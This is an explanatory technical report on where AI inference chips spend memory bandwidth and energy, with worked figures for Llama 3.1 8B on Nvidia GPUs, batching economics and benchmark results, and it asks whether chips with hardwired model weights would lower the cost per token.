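# Inference hardware: where it wastes energy and memory bandwidth, and whether chips built for one AI model would cut costs

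## How a chip runs a language model and how its efficiency is measured

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using a very large body of text, and afterward they stay fixed. Inference is running the trained model. A chip combines the weights with a user's text and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most inference happens in data centers on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks in bulk. The common ones are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue.

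Most of these chips keep the weights in separate memory and read them again for every step of output. Critics consider this wasteful because a finished model's weights never change. A few designers have built one model's weights into the chip itself, so it doesn't have to read them from memory. Whether that would make AI cheaper depends on what an ordinary chip spends its time and energy on, and on how one counts the cost.

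### One token's path through a model

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of near-identical layers. Llama 3 8B, which Meta published in 2024, has 32 layers and about 8 billion weights. When a token enters the model, the chip looks up its vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in this model. Each layer changes the vector a little, and after the last layer one more weight matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the answer, and feeds it back into the model to produce the next one.

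A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part, which holds about two-thirds of the weights, multiplies the vector by large weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function in between. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so Llama 3 8B does roughly 8 billion of each per token.

The other part, attention, lets the token draw on the text before it. Weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, which are themselves vectors. The chip compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions. In the usual notation:

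Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and the softmax function produces the proportions. Each layer runs several of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so inference software stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. For one user its size is:

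2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 8B has eight key-value heads with 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the cache grows by 131,072 bytes with every token and reaches 537 megabytes after 4,096 tokens. Llama 2 7B, an older model of similar size in which all 32 heads keep their own keys and values, needs 2.1 gigabytes for the same length of text. Based on Patel and Singh's figures, the Llama 3 8B cache would reach 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, more than the 16 gigabytes of the weights. Manufacturers cannot build the cache into a chip in advance because it is specific to one conversation and changes with every token.

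### Prefill and decode

In the first phase, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, since they are all available at the start, and fills the KV cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time in a phase called decode, because each step needs the token from the step before.

Prefill and decode need about the same arithmetic per token, but decode needs far more memory traffic per token. During prefill, the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token in the prompt, which may have thousands. During decode, it has to read each weight again for every new token. Operators reduce this traffic by batching several users' requests, so that one read of the weights serves them all. The chip must still read each user's KV cache separately.

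*FengHuang* (2025), which proposes a new memory system, reports that decode in Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, needs about 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation as prefill. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for the two phases, reports that cutting the memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) of a simulated Nvidia H100 GPU by 40% made prefill only 17% slower.

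Engineers capture both cases in one formula, the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

Prefill is usually limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic, and decode by memory bandwidth. Many of the chip's multipliers are idle during decode because data doesn't reach them fast enough, so adding more multipliers doesn't speed up decode.

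### Inside an ordinary accelerator

Google's TPU is a simple first example because it has few parts. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google's online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, describes it as a core for multiplying matrices attached to a stack of fast memory. The core contains a grid of multipliers, a smaller unit for other vector operations, a modest amount of on-chip memory, and a control core that fetches instructions and starts transfers. To multiply two matrices, the chip copies pieces of them from the attached memory to the on-chip memory, feeds them to the grid, and copies the result back. It overlaps these steps so that, ideally, the grid is never idle.

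On-chip memory is SRAM, which is very fast but takes up a lot of expensive chip area per bit. Off-chip memory is DRAM, which is slower but much denser. Most data-center accelerators use DRAM in the form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the processor. An H100 has 50 megabytes of SRAM in its largest shared cache, according to Baseten's *GPU Architecture*. The weights of Llama 3 8B are 320 times that size, so they have to be stored in HBM and streamed through the chip.

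Reading the weights from memory sets a minimum time per token. In a worked problem in the Google guide, a model with 200 billion weights runs on 32 TPUs. At two bytes per weight, each chip must read 12.5 gigabytes per step, which takes about 10 milliseconds. No user can therefore receive more than about 100 tokens per second, however fast the multipliers are, unless the software produces several tokens in one step. Quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, lowers the minimum time. At four bits instead of sixteen, the chip reads a quarter of the bytes, though the answers may be worse.

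Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than computing speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the peak speed of Nvidia's GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Computer architects call this gap the memory wall.

### Von Neumann machines and dataflow machines

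Critics often blame the problem on the "von Neumann" design of today's chips. The term goes back to 1945, when the mathematician John von Neumann described a computer whose processor fetches both instructions and data from a separate memory, carries out the instructions in order, and writes the results back. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) classes both GPUs and ordinary processors as von Neumann designs, because in both a central control unit assigns the work and data move from memory to the arithmetic units and back.

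The von Neumann label fits a GPU only loosely. One instruction drives many arithmetic units at once, so fetching instructions adds little overhead to each multiplication. But a GPU still keeps weights separate from arithmetic, with a connection of limited width between them. Patel and Singh use "von Neumann bottleneck" in this sense, for the traffic of weights and KV cache during decode. A smaller version of the same problem exists within the GPU, because its arithmetic units cannot pass results to each other directly and have to go through shared memory (*Learning on Hardware*, 2021).

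A dataflow architecture spreads the model's operations across the chip, and each unit passes its result straight to the unit that needs it next. *Towards Efficient Control Flow Handling in Spatial Architecture* (2023) explains that a von Neumann unit follows a sequence of instructions, whereas a dataflow unit acts when data with the right tag arrive.

Chip designers also use "dataflow" to mean any accelerator's plan for moving numbers through its grid, which is how *METRO* (2021) defines the word. A TPU has a dataflow in that sense, although it takes instructions and reads its weights from HBM. A dataflow architecture doesn't guarantee that the weights are on the chip, because the model may be too big to fit.

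### Three levels of fixing a chip

A less flexible chip can usually do more work per watt. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) arranges processors along this trade-off, from the ordinary CPU, with very high flexibility and low efficiency, to the custom dataflow ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip whose circuits follow one particular computation. A programmer can change what a CPU does in seconds and what a GPU does in seconds or minutes, while changing the ASIC takes months. The survey's ratings are rough judgments, not measurements, but few engineers would dispute the order. The survey found few such ASICs, which it attributes to most users needing the same hardware to run several models.

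For language models it helps to separate three levels at which a designer can fix a chip.

| What the hardware fixes | What software can still change | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic | The model's architecture and its weights | Compiling the model and loading its weights |
| One model architecture | The weights | Loading weights, if the new model has the same architecture; otherwise a new chip |
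| One model's weights | The user's text, the KV cache and perhaps small corrections to the weights | A new or partly new chip |

Google's TPU is specialized for matrix arithmetic. The startup Etched has designed chips for transformers only, and another startup, Taalas, has built the weights of a single model into a chip. These weights are hardwired, meaning they are part of the chip's physical structure and can't be rewritten.

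Manufacturers print a chip's circuits with photomasks, patterned plates that work somewhat like stencils, and each new design needs a new set. The cost of the masks and design work comes before the first chip is sold, and the industry calls it non-recurring engineering cost, or one-time cost. A respin, which remakes the chip with only some of the masks changed, is a cheaper way to install new weights. A model-specific chip has to earn back its one-time cost while people still want that model.

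### What counts as efficient

A claim that one chip is faster than another can refer to per-user speed, the number of tokens per second that one user receives, or to throughput, the number per second that the chip produces for all its users together. A bigger batch raises throughput but makes each user wait longer for the next token. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX*, illustrate this tradeoff with a city bus and a Ferrari. The two may cost about the same to own, but the bus spreads its cost over dozens of passengers.

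In early 2026 Anthropic began to sell a "fast mode" for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, with roughly 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. Some users guessed that it ran on new hardware. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2* that it doesn't need new hardware, since an operator can run the same model on the same chips at many different settings, from slower service for many users to faster service for a few.

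Energy per token, in joules, is the chip's power in watts divided by its throughput in tokens per second. Many published figures should be read with care because they use the equipment's rated power. Chen and colleagues, who use rated power themselves for now, point out that a system limited by memory bandwidth never draws that much.

Cost per token follows from one formula:

cost per token = (hardware cost per hour + power cost per hour) / tokens per hour

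The hardware cost per hour is the purchase price divided by the chip's working life in hours. With the four-year life that Chen and colleagues assume for large owners, a $35,000 chip costs about $1 an hour. The price of a model-specific chip must also cover a share of the one-time cost, and that share shrinks as the maker sells more chips.

Suppose two chips run the same model on electricity that costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. One serves a single user, and the other serves 200 users in a batch.

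| | Fast chip | Batch chip |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user speed (tokens per second) | 2,000 | 50 |
| Throughput (tokens per second) | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Power | 150 W | 1,000 W |
| Energy per token | 0.075 J | 0.1 J |
| Hardware cost per hour | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Power cost per hour | $0.015 | $0.10 |
| Tokens per hour | 7.2 million | 36 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.28 | $0.09 |

The fast chip serves its user 40 times as quickly as the batch chip and uses a quarter less energy per token, but its tokens cost about three times as much. Electricity has little effect on that cost. To match the batch chip's cost per token, the fast chip would have to cost about 60 cents an hour instead of $2, or produce more tokens per hour.

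The invented numbers understate how much power matters, though not by much. Chen and colleagues estimate that electricity and data-center rent together make up under 20% of the total cost of running a GPU, so a chip that gets 20% fewer tokens from each megawatt raises the total by less than 4%. Energy matters more when a data center has used up its power supply, because joules per token then determine how many tokens the site can produce.

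### The question in two parts

How far are today's chips from the physical limits on joules and memory traffic per token, and how much of that gap could a chip close by fixing the model in hardware? A large gap would not by itself justify fixed chips, because programmable chips can improve too. For example, Ma and Patterson estimate that placing the arithmetic in the bottom layer of the HBM stack would cut power by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth, because the data would travel less far. The chip could still load any model that fits.

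## Nvidia's H200 running Llama 3.1 8B: where memory bandwidth goes

The gap is clearest with a small model on one GPU, because the model fits in that GPU's memory and no data has to cross a network. Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's update of Llama 3 8B, has the same dimensions as its predecessor, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. At 16 bits, its weights therefore also take up 16 gigabytes and its KV cache also grows by 131,072 bytes per token. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, holds 141 gigabytes and reads them at up to 4.8 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's specifications.

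### One user

For each new token, the GPU has to read all 16 gigabytes of weights, which takes 3.3 milliseconds at full bandwidth. One user can therefore get at most 300 tokens per second. In a comparison chart from Taalas, the H200 reaches about 230 with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. This shortfall is normal. In the cost model in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) assumes that an H100 sustains about 75% of its rated bandwidth, and 75% of the H200's limit would be 225 tokens per second.

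Serving one user at 300 tokens per second takes about 0.5% of the H200's peak arithmetic rate. At one multiplication and one addition per weight, that speed requires 4.8 trillion operations per second. Lenovo's product guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board*, lists a peak of 990 trillion for 16-bit numbers with ordinary weights. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion, but that figure applies only when software has set half the weights to zero in a pattern the chip can skip.

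The same percentage follows from two ratios. The H200 can do about 206 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (990 divided by 4.8). Decode for a single user needs only one operation per byte, because each two-byte weight is used in two operations. Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, call the number of operations per byte "arithmetic intensity". Designers and programmers can raise it by storing numbers in fewer bits or by using each number more times per fetch. Four-bit weights would raise the single-user ceiling to 1,200 tokens per second, but the chip would still use only 2% of its peak arithmetic.

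The GPU does sit idle here while it waits for memory. This matters to someone who runs a model alone or to a service that sells the highest possible speed, but most large services can put many users on the same chip.

### Many users

With batching, the users share each reading of the weights, while the GPU still reads every user's KV cache separately. The memory traffic for one token is therefore:

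bytes read per token = weights / batch size + KV cache of one user

One user's cache in Llama 3.1 8B takes up 0.13 gigabytes with 1,000 tokens of context and 1.05 gigabytes with 8,000. In a batch of 64, each token's share of the weights is 0.25 gigabytes, so the GPU reads 0.38 gigabytes per token with 1,000 tokens of context and 1.30 with 8,000. Dividing the H200's memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second by those amounts gives ceilings of about 12,600 and 3,700 tokens per second.

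| Users in the batch | Total tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of context | Per user | Total tokens per second, 8,000 tokens of context | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 298 | 298 | 282 | 282 |
| 8 | 2,250 | 282 | 1,570 | 197 |
| 64 | 12,600 | 197 | 3,700 | 58 |
| 256 | 24,800 | 97 | cache does not fit in memory | – |

These are upper limits set by bandwidth alone, and a real system will fall short of them. At 1,000 tokens of context, a batch of 64 raises throughput 42-fold and uses about 21% of the GPU's peak arithmetic capacity. At 8,000 tokens, the gain is only 13-fold and arithmetic use is about 7% of peak.

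A chip with hardwired weights would not need to fetch them from memory. In the table, weights account for over 90% of memory traffic for a single user with a short context, so such a chip would avoid nearly all of it. In a batch of 64, the share falls to 66% at 1,000 tokens of context and 19% at 8,000. The rest is KV cache, which the chip would still have to store and read.

How large should a batch be? Erdil first answers this for short conversations, where the cache is negligible. The best size is the one at which reading the weights takes exactly as long as the arithmetic:

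best batch size = bytes per weight × peak arithmetic speed / (2 × memory bandwidth)

For the H200 at 16 bits, this batch size is about 206 users. A smaller batch raises the cost per token without speeding up anyone's output, while a larger one slows everyone's output without lowering that cost, because the arithmetic units are already busy.

At about 600 tokens of context (a page of text), reading one user's KV cache takes as long as doing all the arithmetic for that user's next token, roughly 16 microseconds. With longer contexts, no batch size can keep the H200's arithmetic units fully busy on this model at 16 bits.

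Measurements on a real GPU support this. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on an H100 at increasing batch sizes. One of them, OPT-2.7B, went from 225 tokens per second alone to 7,607 in a batch of 256, a gain of about 34-fold for 256 times as many users. Throughput levelled off even though the arithmetic units were not full, contrary to what earlier studies had assumed. Multiplication by weight matrices used memory better as the batch grew, but attention barely improved and spent more than half its cycles waiting for data. Running several copies of a model on the same GPU, so that one could calculate while another waited, raised throughput by 34% for the smallest model and by 7% for OPT-2.7B.

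The four models are old designs in which every attention head keeps its own keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B, groups of four heads share them, which cuts the cache to a quarter. The effect should be milder there, but sharing does not remove it. Erdil concludes that memory bandwidth limits long-context decode at any batch size in models where 4 to 12 heads share keys and values.

His example is Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral whose cache grows by about 360 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens of context, the GPUs have to read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token they generate. With more than about seven users in a batch, they read more data from the cache than from the weights. On H100s that rent for $2 an hour, reading the cache costs about $6 per million tokens generated, before any other expense.

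Model designers can shrink the cache itself. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores a compressed version of the keys and values that takes about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral's figure, though the model is several times larger. But it does about four times as much arithmetic in attention. Erdil estimates that models of this kind can be limited by the chip's arithmetic speed at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, so the bottleneck depends on the model as well as the chip.

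Another remedy is speculative decoding, which makes each reading of memory yield more than one token. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The software keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check, then replaces that token with one from the large model. The probabilities work out so that the text is just what the large model would have produced alone. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of passing and the small model drafts four at a time, the average pass yields:

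(1 − 0.8⁴) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 2.95 tokens

This spreads both the weight reads and the cache reads over several tokens, whereas batching spreads only the weight reads. Erdil estimates that at this acceptance rate it makes Llama 3 70B about 66% faster at the same cost per token and Llama 3.1 405B about twice as fast. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. In his tests on pairs of Llama models, acceptance rates ranged from 70% to 90%.

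### What users lose, and who can fill a batch

In the H200 example, going from one user to 64 at 8,000 tokens of context lowers each user's maximum speed from 282 tokens per second to 58. People read at around five tokens per second, so a person reading a chat answer would hardly notice. The slowdown matters more to a programmer waiting for an AI agent to write and test code, because the whole job takes longer and no one reads most of the output as it appears.

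Customers seem willing to pay a good deal for speed. Erdil assumes that customers choose the service with the highest value of (speed)^α / price, and finds that an α of about 3 best fits 2024 prices and speeds. At that value, a service twice as fast is worth up to eight times the price. Anthropic's fast mode, which offers 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price, corresponds to an α between 2.0 and 2.7, fairly close to Erdil's estimate.

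With α at 3, Erdil's model recommends a batch of 127 for Llama 3 70B on eight H100s, giving each user 69 tokens per second at $0.52 per million tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, it recommends 80 users on 31 GPUs, at 35 tokens per second and $6.54 per million tokens. Providers at those settings leave much of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused. Erdil estimates utilization at about 17% for Llama 3 70B at a somewhat faster setting, compared with perhaps 50% or more during prefill. He thinks this difference explains why providers often charge about a third as much for input tokens as for output tokens.

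Serving Llama 3.1 8B in full batches lowers the cost per token but requires many users. SemiAnalysis, which runs the InferenceX benchmark, puts the cost of an H200 to a large cloud company at $1.22 an hour in *gpt-oss 120B — H200 vs MI325X Performance per Dollar*. If the chip generated tokens as fast as its memory bandwidth allows with 1,000 tokens of context, a million tokens would cost about $1.14 for a lone user and about 3 cents for a user in a full batch of 64. Keeping the batch full all day would take about 9,200 daily users who each receive ten minutes of output, and more in practice because demand is concentrated at certain hours.

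This gives large operators an economy of scale in running models as well as in training them. Erdil models this as a cap on total demand. When too few requests arrive to fill the best batch, an operator has to run a smaller one at a higher cost per token. The advantage ends once an operator can fill the best batch, because serving twice the customers then takes twice the GPUs and the cost per token stays the same. A small model reaches that point with modest traffic, while a model that needs dozens of GPUs requires far more.

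### Adding GPUs instead

An operator who wants more speed per user without giving up batching can split the model across several GPUs, so that each reads only part of the weights. Ten GPUs provide ten times the memory bandwidth of one. However, buying more GPUs does not fully solve the bandwidth problem.

The GPUs have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, though, and each exchange takes a few microseconds however little data it carries. For short contexts Erdil writes the time per token, at the best batch size, as:

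time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × time per hop × 2(√N − 1) + weight bytes / (N × bandwidth)

As the number of GPUs, N, grows, the first term rises and the second shrinks, so beyond some N the model runs slower. With four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop, Llama 3 8B on H100s peaks at 966 tokens per second on 11 GPUs. The H200 has 45% more memory bandwidth, but the same formula gives it a peak of about 1,130 tokens per second, only 17% higher.

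Erdil's rule of thumb for short contexts is that doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by 20% or less. He compares this with the startup Groq, whose chips read their on-chip memory at up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times the H100's rate. In 2024 Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the quickest one on Nvidia hardware. The formula leaves out the time needed to move the data itself, and Erdil's fuller model gives lower speeds, but network delay is the main obstacle in both.

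Looking from the hardware side, Ma and Patterson similarly name memory and interconnect latency, rather than arithmetic, as the main bottlenecks in decode. Designers of AI supercomputers have concentrated on network bandwidth because training sends large blocks of data between chips, but decode sends many small messages, for which latency matters more. Among the model trends they list, longer contexts, long chains of reasoning, image and video input, and retrieval of outside documents all add to the load on memory. Only diffusion, in which a model produces all its output at once and then refines it over repeated passes, mainly needs more arithmetic.

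Ma and Patterson differ somewhat from Erdil in emphasis. They treat decode as inherently memory-bound and batching as a software remedy that eases the problem. Erdil holds that network delay is the tighter limit on speed for short conversations on many GPUs, and that memory bandwidth becomes the limit when contexts grow long. The H200 figures fit both accounts, since a single chip has no network delay between GPUs.

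### Measured throughput on current GPUs

Several groups have measured batched inference with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that its feed-forward layers consist of many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. As a result, the model uses only about 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights for any one token.

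This design changes the benefit of batching. A lone user needs few experts, but different users' tokens go to different ones, so a larger batch makes the GPU read more of the model. Erdil gives a formula for the fraction of expert weights that a batch needs, if tokens spread evenly over the experts:

fraction read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Here b is the batch size and s is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. With s at 32, a batch of one user needs 3% of the expert weights, a batch of 32 needs 64% and a batch of 128 needs 98%. Going from one user to 128 therefore cuts the expert-weight traffic per user only about fourfold. Such a model already has low traffic per user at a batch of one, and reducing it much further takes a very large batch.

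In Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025), increasing the batch from 1 user to 128 on a single H200 raised total throughput 21-fold but cut each user's speed to a sixth. One user received 188 tokens per second. At a batch of 32, each user received 59 and the chip produced 1,888 in total. At 128, each received 31 and the chip produced 3,968. The wait for the first token rose from 0.1 seconds to 3.5.

The one-user result also shows that a sparse model serving one user can run at a tenth of the speed that memory bandwidth would permit. Reading 5.1 billion weights at four bits each takes an H200 about half a millisecond, yet each token took more than five milliseconds. The rest of the time probably went to overheads such as launching operations on the GPU, for which Erdil allows about 4 microseconds each.

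SemiAnalysis tests GPUs with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, so only about one token in nine is output. The figures in its *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*, from runs in spring 2026, count input and output tokens together. The third column below applies the one-in-nine ratio.

| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | All tokens per second per H100 | Output tokens per second, approximate | Cost per million tokens of all kinds |
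|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8,973 | 1,000 | $0.036 |
| 75 | 7,136 | 790 | $0.046 |
| 100 | 5,863 | 650 | $0.055 |
| 150 | 3,931 | 440 | $0.083 |
| 200 | 2,558 | 280 | $0.13 |

Making each user's answer four times as fast cuts throughput to less than a third and raises the cost about 3.6 times. Mistaking the headline number of 8,973 for output would overstate the chip's production ninefold.

Newer GPUs do far better on the same test. At 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* gives 44,489 tokens per second for Nvidia's B200 and 38,497 for AMD's MI355X. The B200's figure is five times the H100's. Ma and Patterson's data on memory stacks imply that the B200 has only about 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so faster low-precision arithmetic and better software must account for part of the gain.

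Linking chips more tightly also seems to help. At 115 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 42,256 tokens per second per chip on the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs share a fast network, against 5,691 on the H200. This sevenfold difference may overstate the rack's advantage, because SemiAnalysis cautions that when prefill and decode run on separate chips, its per-chip figures count only one of the two groups. A large gain is still plausible for a mixture-of-experts model because, as Erdil explains, placing different experts on different GPUs takes much less communication than splitting every matrix across them.

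MLPerf, a benchmark suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons, checks these results under fixed rules. For gpt-oss-120b, MLCommons (2026) measures speed on summarizing medical articles, with the model set to reason only briefly. The "offline" test has no deadline, while the "server" test requires that nearly all users see a first token within 3 seconds and later tokens at most 80 milliseconds apart. In the round published in April 2026, Red Hat, a software company, got 28,680 tokens per second offline and 24,103 in the server test from eight H200s. Eight B200s produced 93,071 and 71,588. The offline results are about 3,600 tokens per second per chip for the H200 and 11,600 for the B200. The deadlines reduced throughput by 16% on the H200s and 23% on the B200s, but 80 milliseconds per token is a loose limit that allows as little as 12.5 tokens per second per user.

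In the same round, the cloud company Lambda reported 160,403 tokens per second offline for Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s, or about 20,000 per chip. Lambda stored the weights in four bits and the KV cache in eight. Each request was to summarize a news article, so the chips also spent time on prefill. The per-chip rate is 87 times the H200's 230 tokens per second for one user. Batching accounts for only part of that gap, because the B200 is a newer chip and the weights are smaller, but measuring a GPU by its speed for one user still misses most of its throughput.

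Software keeps raising these numbers on hardware that operators already own. Lambda's Llama result was up to 9% better than the best result from the same kind of system six months earlier. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software improvements raised performance by as much as 1.6 times between April and the September 2026 round. Nvidia's next GPU generation, Vera Rubin, was 95% faster than the GB300 in that round.

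In November 2026 MLCommons added a benchmark that reports total throughput and per-user speed together across a range of loads. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two of the results for the Vera Rubin NVL72. With five simultaneous requests, the system produced 804 tokens per second in total and 160.9 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 in total and 31.9 for each user, so throughput rose 61-fold while each user's speed fell to about a fifth. At the larger load, one user in ten waited more than 9 seconds for a first token, compared with about 0.2 seconds at the smaller load.

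### Long conversations

Inference workloads are moving toward long contexts, where batching helps least. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that AI agents working over many turns with long contexts now dominate inference traffic. Nvidia (2026) likewise describes agents that carry a growing history from turn to turn. In the *AgentX* benchmark of coding sessions, with contexts of up to a million tokens, more than 95% of the input was already in a KV cache stored from earlier turns. The GPU does not have to recompute that input, but decode still has to read the cache for every new token.

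Llama 3.1 8B accepts up to 131,072 tokens of context. At that length, one user's cache is larger than the model's weights, and the H200 has room for at most seven such users. Memory bandwidth then limits the GPU to about 247 tokens per second in total, or 35 per user. A single user with the same context could get up to 145 tokens per second, so serving seven users raises throughput only 1.7 times. With seven users, the weights make up 12% of the bytes the GPU reads, so a chip with the weights built in would still have to read the other 88%.

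## The energy spent on one token and the physical lower limit

Reading memory takes energy as well as time. A chip with built-in weights would save the energy a GPU uses to fetch them, so its advantage depends on how much of the GPU's total energy use that is. A GPU also uses energy for arithmetic, moving numbers around inside the chip, and staying switched on while it waits.

### Why moving a number costs more than multiplying it

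A chip sends a bit down a wire by charging the wire, which acts as a small capacitor:

energy per bit = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

Longer wires have more capacitance. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts wire capacitance at about 2 picofarads per centimeter, a value that has barely changed since 2007. At 0.7 volts, typical of current chips, charging one centimeter of wire takes roughly 0.5 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), so sending a 16-bit number that far can take 8 pJ. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes only about 0.2 pJ, because the transistors in a multiplier are within micrometers of one another.

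In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published a table of these costs for chips of the 45-nanometer generation. A 16-bit multiplication took 1.1 pJ, reading 64 bits from a small on-chip memory took 10 pJ, and reading 64 bits from DRAM took 1,300 to 2,600 pJ. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) gives the equivalent figures for the 7-nanometer generation:

| Operation | Energy | Energy per 16-bit number |
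|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 0.21 pJ | 0.21 pJ |
| Add two 16-bit numbers | 0.11 pJ | 0.11 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte SRAM | 7.5 pJ | 1.9 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from HBM2 | 350 pJ | 88 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from ordinary DRAM | 1,300 pJ | 325 pJ |

Between the two tables, the energy for a multiplication fell to about a fifth, while the energy for an SRAM read fell by only a quarter. Reading one weight from HBM now takes about 270 times as much energy as the multiplication and addition that use it. Patel and Singh say that DRAM takes about a hundred times as much energy per byte as on-chip memory. The 7-nanometer figures give a ratio of 47 for HBM2 and 173 for ordinary DRAM.

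Newer HBM uses only slightly less energy per bit. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models reads from HBM4, the latest generation, at 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit, depending on speed. At equal speed, that is 3.7% to 9.5% less than HBM3E, the memory on the H200, which implies that the H200's memory uses 6.5 to 7 pJ per bit.

Shortening the wires saves more energy. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (2026) proposes stacking DRAM on top of the processor and puts the energy use at 0.66 pJ per bit, about a tenth of HBM's. Heat is the difficulty, because DRAM must stay below about 85°C to hold its data reliably.

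General-purpose processors also spend energy on handling instructions. The blog post *[Read Paper] Domain-Specific Hardware* summarizes figures from a 2020 paper by William Dally of Nvidia, Yatish Turakhia and Song Han. Adding two 32-bit integers took 0.063 pJ on a 28-nanometer chip, but running an add instruction on an ARM A-15 processor of the same generation took over 250 pJ, about 4,000 times as much. The simplest processors spent over 90% of their energy on fetching and decoding instructions, supplying data, and control, while processors that reorder instructions to run faster spent over 99.9% on these tasks.

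Those percentages describe CPUs, not GPUs, which spread the cost of each instruction over many multipliers.

### An energy budget for one Llama 3.1 8B token

Verhelst and colleagues write the energy of a task as a sum:

energy = operations × energy per operation + bytes read × energy per byte, added up over each level of memory

For one token from Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, the chip does about 8 billion multiply-adds, at 0.32 pJ each by the 7-nanometer figures. It reads 16 gigabytes of weights, shared among the users in the batch, and each user's own KV cache. At 6.7 pJ per bit for HBM, the budget in millijoules (thousandths of a joule) is:

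| | 1 user, 1,000 tokens of context | 64 users, 1,000 tokens | 64 users, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Reading weights from HBM | 858 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Reading the KV cache from HBM | 7.0 | 7.0 | 56 |
| Total | 868 | 23 | 73 |

For a single user, arithmetic uses 0.3% of the energy spent on one token, and reading the weights uses nearly 99%. With 64 users and a short context, the weights' share falls to 58%. With 64 users and a longer context, it falls to 18%, and reading the KV cache uses 77%.

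Saving energy requires larger batches than saving time. The H200's best batch size for short contexts is 206 users, but at that size reading the weights still takes more energy than the arithmetic. The two become equal at about 335 users. Verhelst and colleagues point out that arithmetic can limit a chip's speed while memory dominates its energy use, because speed depends on the slowest part and energy is the sum over all the parts.

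The budget leaves out the energy used to move numbers inside the chip, which can be large. If every multiply-add read its weight from an 8-kilobyte SRAM, the reads would add 15 millijoules per token, more than it takes to read the weights from HBM at a batch size of 64. Accelerators avoid much of this by using each number many times once it is close to the multipliers.

### Measured joules per token

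Real GPUs use several times more energy than the budget. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on one H100 and measured the energy used by the whole GPU board while the model solved school math problems. Each output token took 4.03 joules with one user, 0.29 with 16 and 0.091 with 64. Batching cut energy per token 44-fold, but even the lowest figure is at least four times the budget.

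Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, found where much of the difference goes. They measured board energy during decode on Nvidia's GH200 and GB300 chips for three models of 7 to 14 billion weights and fitted this formula:

energy per token = constant + a × gigabytes of weights per token + b × gigabytes of KV cache per token + P × seconds per token

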